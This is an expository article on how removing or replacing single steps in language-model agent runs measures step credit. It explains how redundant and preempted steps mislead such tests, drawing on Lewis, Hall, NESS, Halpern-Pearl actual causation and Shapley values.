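# Redundant steps, preempted steps and unrealistic deletions in counterfactual tests of agent step credit

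## Agent steps, credit and the ablation test

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in a series of steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as running a command, querying a database or clicking a link, and then reads the result. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task repeatedly, a checker scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually the score comes only at the end of an attempt, so the training method needs a way to determine each step's credit, which is the share of the score that the step deserves.

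A common counterfactual test of step credit is to remove or replace one step and compare the new outcome with the old one. If the agent would have succeeded anyway, the step looks worthless. That verdict is often right, but it can be wrong even when the tester is careful.

### One reward for a long trajectory

The full record of one run is a trajectory. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, which presents a method for finding the step that made a run fail, writes it as

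τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here s₀ is the starting state (the instructions, the list of tools and any earlier messages), each a is an action, each o is the observation that the environment returns, and y is the outcome, a score between 0 and 1. A step is an action and the observation that follows it.

*From Reasoning to Agentic*, Chenchen Zhang's 2026 survey of credit methods for language models, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one software-engineering set-up in which the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The whole run receives a single score, which in many benchmarks is either 0 or 1.

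The difficulty is much older than language models. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) opens with a 1961 passage in which Marvin Minsky asks, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" One widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every step of a run the same credit. It runs the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every step of a successful run receives about +1.73 and every step of a failed run about −0.58. In a successful run, the step that reopened an empty drawer therefore receives the same credit as the step that found the missing object.

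Over enough runs, some of the misplaced credit averages out, because pointless steps appear in failures as well as successes. This takes many runs, though, and it can't happen when every attempt at a task fails, because the differences within the group are then zero. Fan and colleagues found that every attempt failed in 9 of the 16 task groups in their first round of training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

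### Policy, value and advantage

The agent's policy, π(a | h), is the probability that it takes action a after history h, which is everything in the trajectory up to that point. The agent draws its action from this distribution, so two runs from the same history can differ.

The value of a history is the reward to expect from there on, with the policy making all the remaining choices. The action value is the same expectation once the agent has also taken a particular action:

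V(h) = E[R | h]

Q(h, a) = E[R | h, a]

The advantage is the difference between them:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a single message in a team of language-model agents as this difference.

For example, suppose an agent meets an error message. With probability 0.8 it reads the log and then completes the task 90% of the time. With probability 0.2 it restarts the program and then completes the task 40% of the time. The value before the choice is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so reading the log has an advantage of +0.10 and restarting has an advantage of −0.40.

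The baseline is the agent's own average behaviour at that point. If the agent always read the log, V and Q would be equal and the advantage of reading it would be zero, even if no run could succeed without it. Zero is the right value for training, because an action the agent always takes can't be made more likely, but it doesn't show whether the success depended on the step.

### Moving the reward to earlier steps

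The training algorithm has to estimate V and Q or find a substitute for them. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward redistribution, an influential approach that spreads the reward at the end of a run over its steps while keeping the run's total the same. The paper proves that the same policies are optimal under the new rewards and the original one.

One way to assign credit is to train a neural network to predict the final reward from the sequence so far. A step's credit is the change in the prediction when that step is added. If the prediction starts at 0.3, stays there after one step, rises to 0.8 after the next and ends at 1 after the third, the three steps receive 0, 0.5 and 0.2. In the ideal case, the expected credit equals the difference between successive action values. This is close to the advantage but not identical, because the difference also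 includes any good or bad luck in the observation between the two actions.

Recent methods for language-model agents are less strict about making step credits add up to the original reward. Fan and colleagues use a general-purpose model to estimate the probability that each step made progress, standardise the estimates, and add them to the advantage that GRPO computes. This adds extra reward rather than dividing the existing reward, and they acknowledge that it can change the policy that training converges to. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, train agents to build machine-learning models, where an early check on the data may help only through a later choice of preprocessing. Their credit score measures how much more probable the agent's tool call becomes when the scoring model is also given a summary of a correct solution.

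Neither quantity is an advantage as defined by the formula above. Other methods estimate the advantage from observed rewards, but those rewards also depend on later actions and on how the environment responds, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaStep*. Two methods can therefore give the same step quite different credit, and ordinary trajectories don't include correct values to check them against.

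### Edit a step, get a new outcome, compare

This is where the ablation test comes in. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of what agent steps cost and contribute, write the contribution of an event e as

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅])

U(τ) is the usefulness of the run as it happened, and the second term is its usefulness with e replaced by a baseline. Testing each step alone in this way gives leave-one-out scores. Liu and Li rank this kind of evidence above indirect signs of progress and traces of which information later steps used, because only the ablation measures a change in the outcome.

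Yu and colleagues used such a test to check their own credit scores. They saved the agent's history and workspace at a diagnostic tool call and continued the run twice from there, with matching random seeds and the same remaining budget. In one continuation the agent received the tool's real output, and in the other it received an output with the same structure and status but with the measurements and conclusions marked as unavailable. Withholding this information lowered the success rate from 76.5% to 50.4% for calls with high credit, and from 63.0% to 58.0% for calls with low credit.

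That is decent evidence that the scores identify calls the agent relies on. But the two groups of calls can differ in the kind of tool and the state of the task, so the contrast may not be entirely due to credit. In the same experiment, masking high-scoring calls reduced performance by only 4.6 points when the agent had trained on final outcomes alone. The effect of a step depends on what the agent does with it afterwards, so an ablation measures the step's effect for a particular agent.

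A run that failed once might succeed on a second try with no edit, so its original outcome is not a reliable baseline for edited runs. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, an audit of step credit on ALFWorld, Haiyue Zhang (2026) therefore restores the history, executes either the agent's original action or one of four alternatives, and lets the same policy finish the run each time. The measured effect is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. For the same reason, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark on diagnosing failed runs, subtract what they call a placebo, which is the success rate when the agent's own action is restored and continued in the same way.

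### What stands in for the step, and what comes after

"Remove the step and see what happens" sounds like one experiment. It is a family of them, and Chenchen Zhang's survey gives a formula that makes the members visible:

Δ = E[R(run with the actual action) − R(run with a reference action)]

Both runs start from the same state. To complete the definition, the tester must specify how to choose the reference action and what governs the rest of the run. Changing either gives a different quantity, though people may call them all "credit".

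The simplest ablation deletes a step and puts nothing in its place. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which studies agents that search for documents, deletes one document from the results of one search step and leaves the other nine in place. Deletion makes many steps look unnecessary. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), which studies written solutions to mathematics problems, more than 90% of single steps can be deleted without changing the judged answer. A tester can also keep the step but replace its content with a blank message or a masked output like the one in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

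Another option is to let the agent choose again. Shah draws a new action from the unchanged policy at the tested step, which may happen to match the original. Chen and colleagues draw several alternative messages from the policy at the same history and compare their outcomes. Both use on-policy replacements, meaning ones the agent could plausibly have produced at that point.

The tester can also replace a step with a better one. In Canale and Soulis's benchmark, a second model proposes a single corrected action, and the score measures how far that correction rescues the run. *Project Ariadne* (2026) instead substitutes a reasoning step that contradicts the original. A correction measures how much changing a step can help the run, while a contradiction measures how much it can harm the run, so the two tests need not identify the same steps as important. An unnatural replacement can also distort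 the results.

The other choice is how to continue the run after the edit. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove a step from a successful run and replay the remaining recorded actions in the environment, skipping any that have become impossible. If the task still succeeds, they label the removed step redundant, along with the later steps that depended on it; otherwise, they label the removed step necessary.

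Copying takes little compute and needs no new output from the agent, but the agent chose the recorded actions for the situation it was in at the time. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes the clothes. The detour and the return are both pointless. Yet if the tester removes only the return, the copied run fails because the agent is still in the bathroom when it tries to take the clothes.

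The alternative is a re-run continuation, in which the policy generates everything after the edit again. All the replay experiments above by Shah, by Haiyue Zhang, by Chen and colleagues and by Canale and Soulis work this way. The agent in the bathroom can then notice where it is and walk back. A re-run measures how well this agent would have done with the replacement, including its ability to recover, whereas copying measures whether the rest of the recorded plan still works. Re-running takes more computation and adds noise, because the policy samples each later choice again. The tester must also restore the environment to its state before the step. Canale and Soulis check that every earlier observation matches the original byte for byte before they intervene.

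Copying fails altogether for steps that only gather information. A query of this kind leaves the environment unchanged, so all the recorded actions after it remain possible without it and lead to the same result. Wen and colleagues recognise this and label all such steps necessary by default, without testing them. This exempts a sizeable share of the steps taken by agents that mostly look things up.

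### A configuration value with two sources

In a small example, an agent must report a configuration value, such as the number of seconds before a server closes an idle connection. It can query the documentation and the source code before answering. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each query counts as a separate step, even when the agent launches both at once. For simplicity, the agent always answers correctly if it has seen the value and incorrectly if it has not.

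Both queries only gather information. If a tester deleted one and copied the rest of the record, the answer would be unchanged and the reward would stay at 1, whatever the query had contributed. The test can measure that contribution only if the agent generates at least its answer again after the deletion.

The recorded run ends with reward 1 in each of three variants:

- Variant A: both queries return the value, and the agent uses both results in its answer.
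- Variant B: the documentation query succeeds, and the agent answers from it without looking at the code. Had that query failed, the agent would have queried the code successfully with probability 0.9.
- Variant C: the agent launches both queries at once. The documentation result arrives first and the agent uses it; the agent ignores the code result.

An ablation test on runs like these can mislead in three ways. Another step may have done the same work, or would have done it if needed, so the agent still gets the reward without a step that mattered. The edit may create a trajectory that the agent would never produce, so the new outcome reflects the agent's response to a strange situation more than the step's value. The result may also hold only for the replacement the tester chose, when another reasonable choice would have reversed it.

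## What theories of causation say about backups and duplicates

The ablation test rests on an idea that David Hume stated in 1748, when he wrote of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers know this as the but-for test: an act caused an injury if, but for the act, the injury would not have happened. The ablation test is used to find out what one step did in one run, so its target is an actual cause, an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the general statement that smoking causes lung cancer with a claim about an actual cause, that one man's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year.

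The but-for test has trouble with all three variants of the configuration example. In variant A, the agent would still have answered correctly with either query missing, but not with both missing, so by this test neither query caused the right answer. This is overdetermination, because each query sufficed and both took effect. Variants B and C are cases of preemption, in which one query produced the answer and a backup would have produced it otherwise.

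### Lewis's chains of dependence

The modern counterfactual theory of causation starts with Lewis's *Causation* (1973). To say what would have happened without an event, Lewis compares possible worlds by their overall similarity to the actual one. "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A and without C. Roughly, you remove the event while changing as little else as possible and see what follows. If two events both occurred, the later one depends causally on the earlier one when the later event would not have occurred without the earlier one.

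Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not necessary. An event can also cause another through a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before.

The chain handles variant B. Lewis assumed deterministic laws, so we can assume for the moment that the backup never fails. The correct answer does not depend on the documentation query, since the agent would otherwise have queried the code. But there is an event in between, which is that the agent has the value from the documentation as it begins to write its answer. That event depends on the documentation query. The answer depends on that event, because the agent has by then passed up the code query and would have had nothing to answer from if the value had vanished. The query is therefore a cause of the answer, because two links of dependence connect them.

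When asking whether the answer depended on the value, Lewis and most other counterfactual theorists keep the past as it was and change only the value. They reject backtracking, which is reasoning from a later event back to an earlier one. It would be backtracking to argue that if the value had been missing, the documentation query must have failed, so the agent would have queried the code and still answered correctly. A tester who blanks out a tool result late in a saved run similarly leaves the earlier steps unchanged.

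Variant B is early preemption, in which the main process shuts off the backup before the outcome occurs, so for a while the outcome depends entirely on the main process. Late preemption has no such interval. In the stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock is still on its way until the moment of impact, so if Suzy's rock had disappeared in mid-air, the bottle would have broken anyway. The shattering therefore does not depend on any stage of her rock's flight, and the chain of dependence that starts with her throw does not reach it.

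Variant C resembles the thrown rocks, provided that the code result stays readable until the agent answers. If the documentation result were removed at any earlier moment, the agent would read the code result instead. If the agent had discarded the code result as soon as the documentation arrived, then for a time only the documentation could have supplied the answer, and the chain would work again. Whether C is early or late preemption therefore depends on how long the code result stays readable, which the trajectory may not record.

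Lewis and many others rejected the reply that Billy's rock would have caused a different breaking a moment later, so that the actual breaking did depend on Suzy's throw. McDonnell's *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* explains why: if such small differences make a breaking a different event, then a dog barking in the distance, which makes the glass tremble imperceptibly, is also a cause of the breaking. The reply helps even less with agents, because a reward of 0 or 1 records only whether the answer was right. Doubts about preemption eventually led Lewis to revise his theory quite radically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts.

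Chains also count some events as causes that few people would accept. In an example that McDonnell discusses, Suzy breaks her right wrist while skiing, writes a philosophy paper with her left hand and publishes it. The left-handed writing depended on the accident and the publication depended on the writing, yet few people would call the accident a cause of the publication. The same pattern often occurs with agents, as when an agent corrupts a file, notices and repairs it. The repair depends on the corruption and the success depends on the repair, so Lewis's definition makes the corruption a cause of the success. A credit method built on chains would reward the agent for errors that it later repaired.

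### Production, and the lawyers' test

Hall concludes in *Two Concepts of Causation* that "cause" covers two relations. One is counterfactual dependence. The other is production, which holds when one event helps to generate or bring about another. According to Hall, production is transitive and runs through an unbroken sequence of intermediate events. Whether a process is causal also depends only on its own character and the laws of nature, not on what else is present. This last property matters for backups because Billy's throw changes whether the shattering depends on Suzy without changing what her rock does to the bottle.

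Dependence is sufficient for causation and allows omissions to be causes. Hall argues that these theses clash with the theses about production in cases of double prevention, where one event stops something that would have stopped the outcome. Suppose an agent cancels a scheduled job that would have overwritten its finished file. The success depends on the cancellation, but no unbroken sequence of events leads from the cancellation to the file's contents. Hall accepts all the theses and concludes that they describe two different relations.

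Some philosophers resist the split. In his talk *Causal Reality*, Strevens proposes a single underlying causal structure that we describe at two levels. The disagreement matters less for ablation tests than it might seem, because on either view "what generated this answer?" and "what would have happened without this step?" can have different answers.

They can also call for different evidence. The philosopher Maudlin imagines a particle that starts to move in a world where forces act only at tiny distances. If just one other particle came close enough, we know the collision caused the movement. But we don't know what would have happened without the collision, because nearby equipment might have been tracking the particles, ready to move the first one if they didn't collide. Similarly, a record showing that an agent copied its answer from the documentation would be good evidence of production,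 even if nobody knew what the agent would have done without the documentation.

Legal scholars have a test that also gets overdetermination right. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described it, and Richard Wright developed it under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. In variant A, the documentation query and the agent's habit of reporting a value it has seen are together sufficient for the right answer, but the habit alone is not. The same holds for the code query, so both queries are causes.

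Preemption is harder for NESS. In an example of Wright's, Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, and Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works. The poisoned tea and Victoria's drinking it form a set of conditions that seems sufficient for her death, and would not be sufficient without the poison, so NESS counts Paula's poisoning as a cause. Wright answers that the poison could be a cause only if Victoria was alive when it took effect. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, replies that someone who drinks lethal tea will be dead whether or not a bullet gets there first, so the set was still sufficient. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions to the set, such as that Victoria was not immune or that nobody gave her an antidote.

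Halpern fixes this by requiring strong sufficiency. A set is strongly sufficient if it still guarantees the outcome when we add any other facts that were true on the occasion. In variant C, the code query alone looks sufficient for the right answer, but it no longer guarantees that answer once we add the fact that the agent did not read the code result. The code query is therefore not a cause, while the documentation query remains one. Applying this version requires a causal model that specifies which facts to consider and what each of them depends on.

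### Structural equations

A structural causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each variable that the model explains. Variables with equations are endogenous, and values from outside the model, such as the weather or a random draw, are exogenous. Each equation works like an assignment in a programming language, where the variable on the left is computed from those on the right. To intervene on a variable, the modeller replaces its equation with a constant and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

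For the configuration example, let D = 1 if the documentation query succeeds, K = 1 if the code query succeeds, and Y = 1 if the answer is right. In variant A the equation for the answer is

Y = D ∨ K

so Y is 1 if at least one of D and K is 1. In the actual run, all three are 1.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, first published a definition of actual causation in these terms in 2001. Its basic move is to apply the but-for test in an altered situation. Write [X ← x′] φ for "φ would hold if X were set to x′". Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold. (X can stand for several variables at once.)

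- AC1: X = x and φ both actually hold.
- AC2: The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ and w such that (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, and (b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Part (a) of AC2 is the but-for test, except that the variables in W may be set to other values. Part (b) requires that the candidate cause still brings about the outcome when W is changed in this way, even if variables along the cause's path keep their actual values. Without the minimality condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire whenever dropping the cigarette alone did.

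Because the 2001 definition allows changes to W, it can count the wrong events as causes. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it allows a test in which B shoots and C does not. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl tightened part (b) by requiring it to hold also when only some of the variables in W change to their new values. This fixed the prisoner case, but other counterexamples followed.

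Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler. AC1 and AC3 stay, and AC2 becomes:

- AC2, modified: There is a set W of variables and a value x′ such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w stands for the values that W actually had.

The modeller may now freeze variables only at their actual values. Part (b) becomes redundant because AC1 implies it. The frozen set W with its values, together with the alternative value x′, is called a witness. When a cause consists of several variables, each counts as part of the cause.

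Halpern shows that if changing one variable is enough to change the outcome, that variable is a but-for cause and counts as a cause under all three versions, without freezing any other variables. So in a deterministic system with an accurate model, an ablation that flips the outcome identifies a cause under all three. Their disagreements concern steps whose removal doesn't change the outcome.

### The three variants under the definitions

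Under the 2001 definition, each query in variant A is a cause. The documentation query qualifies because, with K set to 0, the answer is right if D = 1 and wrong if D = 0. The modified definition does not allow that setting, since K was actually 1. With K frozen at 1, or left alone, the answer is right whatever D is. Only changing both queries gives a wrong answer, so the pair is the cause and each query is part of it. If the answer had needed both queries, each would have been a cause by itself, so the modified definition distinguishes duplicates from steps that work together. Dividing credit between the duplicates requires a graded measure, such as degree of responsibility.

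Variant B needs an equation for the backup. Let U be an exogenous variable that is 1 if the code query would succeed when called upon, which happens nine times in ten. Then

K = ¬D ∧ U

Y = D ∨ K

and in the actual run D = 1, K = 0 and Y = 1. If U = 1, setting D to 0 brings in the backup and the answer is still right, so the but-for test misses the documentation query. The modified definition lets us freeze K at 0, because there was in fact no code query. With K frozen, setting D to 0 makes the answer wrong, and the documentation query is a cause. If U = 0, it is a cause anyway, because the backup would have failed. The verdict is the same whatever the luck of the run.

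Variant C, written as Y = D ∨ K with both queries returning the value, has the same equation as variant A. Any definition that looks only at the equations must treat the two alike, making the ignored code query part of the cause. To tell them apart, the model needs variables for which result the agent read:

R_D = D

R_K = K ∧ ¬R_D

Y = R_D ∨ R_K

In the actual run, R_D = 1 and R_K = 0. If we freeze R_K at 0 and set D to 0, the answer is wrong, so the documentation query is a cause. No such freeze makes the answer depend on the code query, because the agent has the value from the documentation whatever K is, so the code query is not even part of a cause. Pearl and Halpern treat the bottle in the same way, adding variables for whose rock hits it.

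The verdicts are also right for the file that the agent corrupted and then repaired. The repair is a but-for cause of the success. The corruption is not a cause, because without it the file would have been fine whether or not the agent made the repair.

### A tenth of the reward or all of it

The definitions recover the documentation query in B and C by freezing something that an ordinary re-run leaves free. The expected reward under the two procedures shows how far apart they can be:

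| Variant | Remove the documentation query, re-run the rest | Remove it and freeze the unused alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 1 | No alternative went unused |
| B | 1 to 0.9 | 1 to 0, with no successful code query |
| C | 1 to 1 | 1 to 0, with the code result unread |

In variant B, the re-run finds an effect of 0.1 and the frozen version finds an effect of 1. The 0.1 is an average over re-runs. In nine out of ten, the agent finds the value in the code and loses nothing, and in the tenth it loses everything. Freezing K at 0 selects only that tenth case, which is physically possible but which the policy would produce only one time in ten. In variant C, the agent always reads the code result if it has no other, so the frozen case would never occur.

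The gap widens as agents improve. If the backup succeeds with probability b, removing the documentation query and re-running lowers the probability of success by 1 − b. An agent that recovers from nearly everything will show almost no effect for nearly any single step, even though particular steps produced each of its answers.

The small effect is a mistake if the tester takes it to describe how this answer came about, because the documentation query alone supplied the value. Someone who wants to know where a wrong value came from, or whether the agent relied on a source it should not have used, needs to find that query, but an effect of 0.1 could easily put it below the threshold for steps worth examining. In Hall's terms, this person is asking about production, while the re-run measures dependence.

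The small number is the right one for choosing what to do. Suppose the documentation query lowers the reward by 0.3, perhaps because it is slow, and the code query lowers it by 0.1. Starting with the documentation yields 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An agent that skips it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from the code, so skipping it is better. The frozen comparison is between 0.7 and 0, which makes the documentation query look indispensable. A training method that used this comparison would teach the agent to keep making a query it can do without.

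The advantage is smaller still. If the agent starts with the documentation half the time and otherwise relies on the code, its expected reward before choosing, leaving costs aside, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the advantage of the documentation query is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. This calculation is correct, but its result depends on the policy having a good backup. If the agent had no access to the code, the same query would be worth the whole reward, even though the past run would be unchanged.

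McDonnell finds that the philosophical debate also fails to separate contributing to an outcome from making a difference to it. When a firing squad of eight shoots a prisoner and every bullet would have been fatal on its own, each shooter contributed to the death, but none of them made the difference between the prisoner's living and dying. McDonnell attributes the puzzle to wanting one concept to give both results, but stays neutral on which concept philosophers should analyse. A tester can't be quite so neutral, because someone has to decide how to use the measured effect. An effect of 0.1 is a sound estimate of what the choice was worth, but it would be wrong to report that the documentation query contributed a tenth of the answer.

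### Which variables, and which situations count

Freezing variables works only if the model contains the right ones, and this dependence on the choice of model is the most persistent objection to the Halpern-Pearl definitions. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that two closely related models of the same story can give different answers about whether one event caused another.

A railway example of Hall's shows how this affects variant B. An engineer flips a switch, and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives as it would have anyway. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival under the modified definition, because the train arrives on either track. If "went left" and "went right" are separate variables, we can hold "went left" at no and suppose that the engineer did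 not flip the switch. The train then takes neither track and does not arrive, so flipping the switch is a cause. Variant B has the same equations if its backup never fails. The documentation query is therefore not a cause if a tester records one variable, "the source the agent consulted", but it is a cause if the tester records each query separately.

Variant A is no more stable. Halpern considers a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist's match, and adds variables for whether the fire began through lightning alone, the match alone, or both together. If the first two variables are held at their actual value of "no", removing the lightning prevents the fire. The lightning and the match, which were each only part of a cause before the variables were added, are now each a cause by themselves. The same addition would make each query in A a cause by itself. Halpern defends this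 result on the grounds that a modeller who includes the mechanism evidently cares about it, and that without the lightning the fire would have come about through a different mechanism.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values the other variables could have taken. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier definitions, the smaller polluter is a cause only if the larger one could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. If the larger one could only have dumped 0 or 100, the smaller one is not a cause. Theories of contrastive causation state such alternatives explicitly in the causal claim.

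Defenders reply that the models at least make these choices explicit. Halpern argues that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model, and that it helps to be able to describe exactly how two models differ. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, discuss what makes a model appropriate and hold that a suitable choice of variables can accommodate conflicting intuitions. This is a fair defence of the framework, but the person using it still has to choose a suitable model. Agent records settle part of that choice because they list every query and result. However, they don't usually show which result the agent used, and the verdict in C depends on that variable.

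Another objection is that even a complete set of equations may not be enough to identify causes. Halpern discusses an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee although nobody has poisoned it. The person survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and here both are true. Apart from the variable names, the equations are the same as those for the doubly caused fire and variant A. Under the earlier definitions, the antidote is therefore a cause of the survival, which most people deny.

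Halpern responded in 2008 by adding a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A witness then counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. People do not normally poison coffee, so a situation with poison in it can't show that the antidote mattered. The ranking also limits blame for omissions. If a hospital has a hundred doctors and the one assigned to a patient forgets the treatment, the other ninety-nine also failed to treat him, but it would have been abnormal for any of them to treat him. Without a restriction like this, every tool that an agent never called could be a cause of its failure.

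Normality helps less with variant B. In another coffee example, which Halpern takes from Hitchcock, the poisoner adds poison only because the antidote is already there, in order to make the bodyguard look good. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under every version of the definition. Most people would not call it a cause, and the normality ranking also rules it out, because a situation in which the poisoner acts without the antidote is less normal than what happened. But variant B with a perfect backup has the same equations, with a successful code query in place of "no poison" and the documentation query in place of "antidote". The witness in B is a situation in which the documentation query fails and the agent still does not get the value from the code. If normality follows the policy's habits, that situation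 is also less normal than the actual run, so the documentation query no longer counts as a cause.

So the restriction that removes an unwanted cause in the coffee case also removes a wanted one in the agent run. A modeller can rank the situations differently, for instance by treating an agent that makes no queries as perfectly normal, but the equations don't require this. The cases seem to differ in production, because the value passes from the documentation into the answer, whereas the antidote only cancels a danger that it prompted.

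### Models with chance in them

The definitions so far assume that the equations and the exogenous values fix everything else. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) keeps that assumption in explaining the crashes of a simulated self-driving car. It looks for a smallest set of obstacles that would still produce the crash if all the others were masked, and treats the surroundings as the only source of variation. A language model that samples its actions adds another source, as with the 0.9 in variant B.

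One way to model chance is to put it all into exogenous variables such as U. Every run then has a hidden fact about whether the backup would have worked. The documentation query is a but-for cause in one run out of ten and a cause under the modified definition in all ten. In a nondeterministic model, an equation may instead permit more than one value. After a failed documentation query, both continuations are possible, and there need be no fact about which one this run would have taken. Fixing the random seed selects one continuation, but somewhat arbitrarily, because after the edit the same random numbers select among different words.

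Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Their example is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit and is refused. Changing only her sex would not have helped, because the bank would then have checked her credit. Improving only her credit would not have helped either, because the bank would still have rejected her as a woman. But if the fact that she did not fail a credit check is frozen, her sex counts as the cause. The modified definition tests whether any such witness, or set of frozen facts, exists. Urbaniak and colleagues instead draw sets of variables to freeze at random, using weights that the analyst chooses, and average the results. With this freezing, their method ranks Alice's sex above her credit, and without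 it the order is reversed.

In variant B, a simplified version of the method that checks only whether removing the documentation query spoils the answer could give any score between the two rival effects. The score depends on the weights, so the dispute about B is now about how to choose them. If half the weight goes to freezing the missing code query and half to freezing nothing, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

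Urbaniak and colleagues suggest giving less weight to freak circumstances. In their example, a match dropped far from a petrol station starts a fire there only because it sets a passing squirrel's tail alight. The unlikely event in that example actually happened. In B, the absence of a code query was expected after the documentation had supplied the value, and it becomes unlikely only when the tester removes the documentation. Weighting events by how ordinary they actually were would therefore leave the effect of 1 largely intact. If the code query instead fails as often as it would under the policy after the edit, the effect is 0.1 again.

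Computation is a separate obstacle. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give the first procedure guaranteed to list every actual cause of an outcome under the modified definition. The computation it needs grows exponentially in the worst case, and they found it practical for models of up to 15 variables, while many agent runs have more than 15 steps. Sampling, as Urbaniak and colleagues do it, works on larger models, but it can miss a dependence that only a few rare witnesses reveal, or the other witnesses can outweigh it.

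Both methods also require an existing causal model. A tester who has only the agent can still remove the documentation query and re-run, and can easily block the code query too, since the tester controls the tools. But to hold fixed "the agent did not read the code result" while that result is in the agent's context, the tester would have to intervene inside the language model. Removing the result from the context would be a different edit.

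## Dividing credit among steps that duplicate each other

Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the two queries in variant A are parts of one cause, but the definition doesn't specify how much of the reward a training method should give each query. Leave-one-out scores from single ablations are the most direct candidate for these shares, but they can add up to far less or far more than the reward.

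### Removing one step, or both

Let v(S) be the expected reward when the agent keeps the results of the steps in the set S and loses the results of all the others. For the moment, the agent may not make new queries and can only write its answer again. With D for the documentation query and K for the code query, variant A has

v(∅) = 0 and v({D}) = v({K}) = v({D, K}) = 1

The documentation query's leave-one-out score is v({D, K}) − v({K}) = 1 − 1 = 0. The code query also scores 0, but removing both queries reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

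Now suppose the documentation gives the server's timeout as a number of ticks and only the code gives the length of a tick. The agent needs both results, so v({D, K}) is still 1 but v({D}) and v({K}) are 0. Each query scores 1, so the scores total 2 although the reward is 1. A training method that used these scores would give no credit to duplicate queries and twice the reward to a pair that is needed together.

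Joint removal exposes both errors. The interaction between the two queries is

v({D, K}) − v({D}) − v({K}) + v(∅)

This quantity is −1 for the duplicates, +1 for the pair of steps that are both needed for the answer, and 0 for steps that contribute independently. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding harmful records in an agent's memory, uses the same quantity to diagnose how records interact. It is hard to know which steps to remove together. If three steps duplicate one another, removing any two still leaves the third to supply the answer. A run of 30 steps has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples to choose from.

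### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are steps. Imagine adding them one at a time in a random order, and note how much v changes when each one joins. A step's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of steps that leaves out step i, and n is the number of steps. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the steps in S come before i.

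Two queries can join in either order. In variant A, the first to join raises v from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each query joins first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If the answer needs both queries, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again gets ½.

The shares always add up to v(all steps) − v(∅). Steps that contribute equally to every set get equal shares, and a step that never changes v gets nothing. If the reward is a sum of two parts, a step's share is the sum of its shares of the two parts. No other rule has all four properties.

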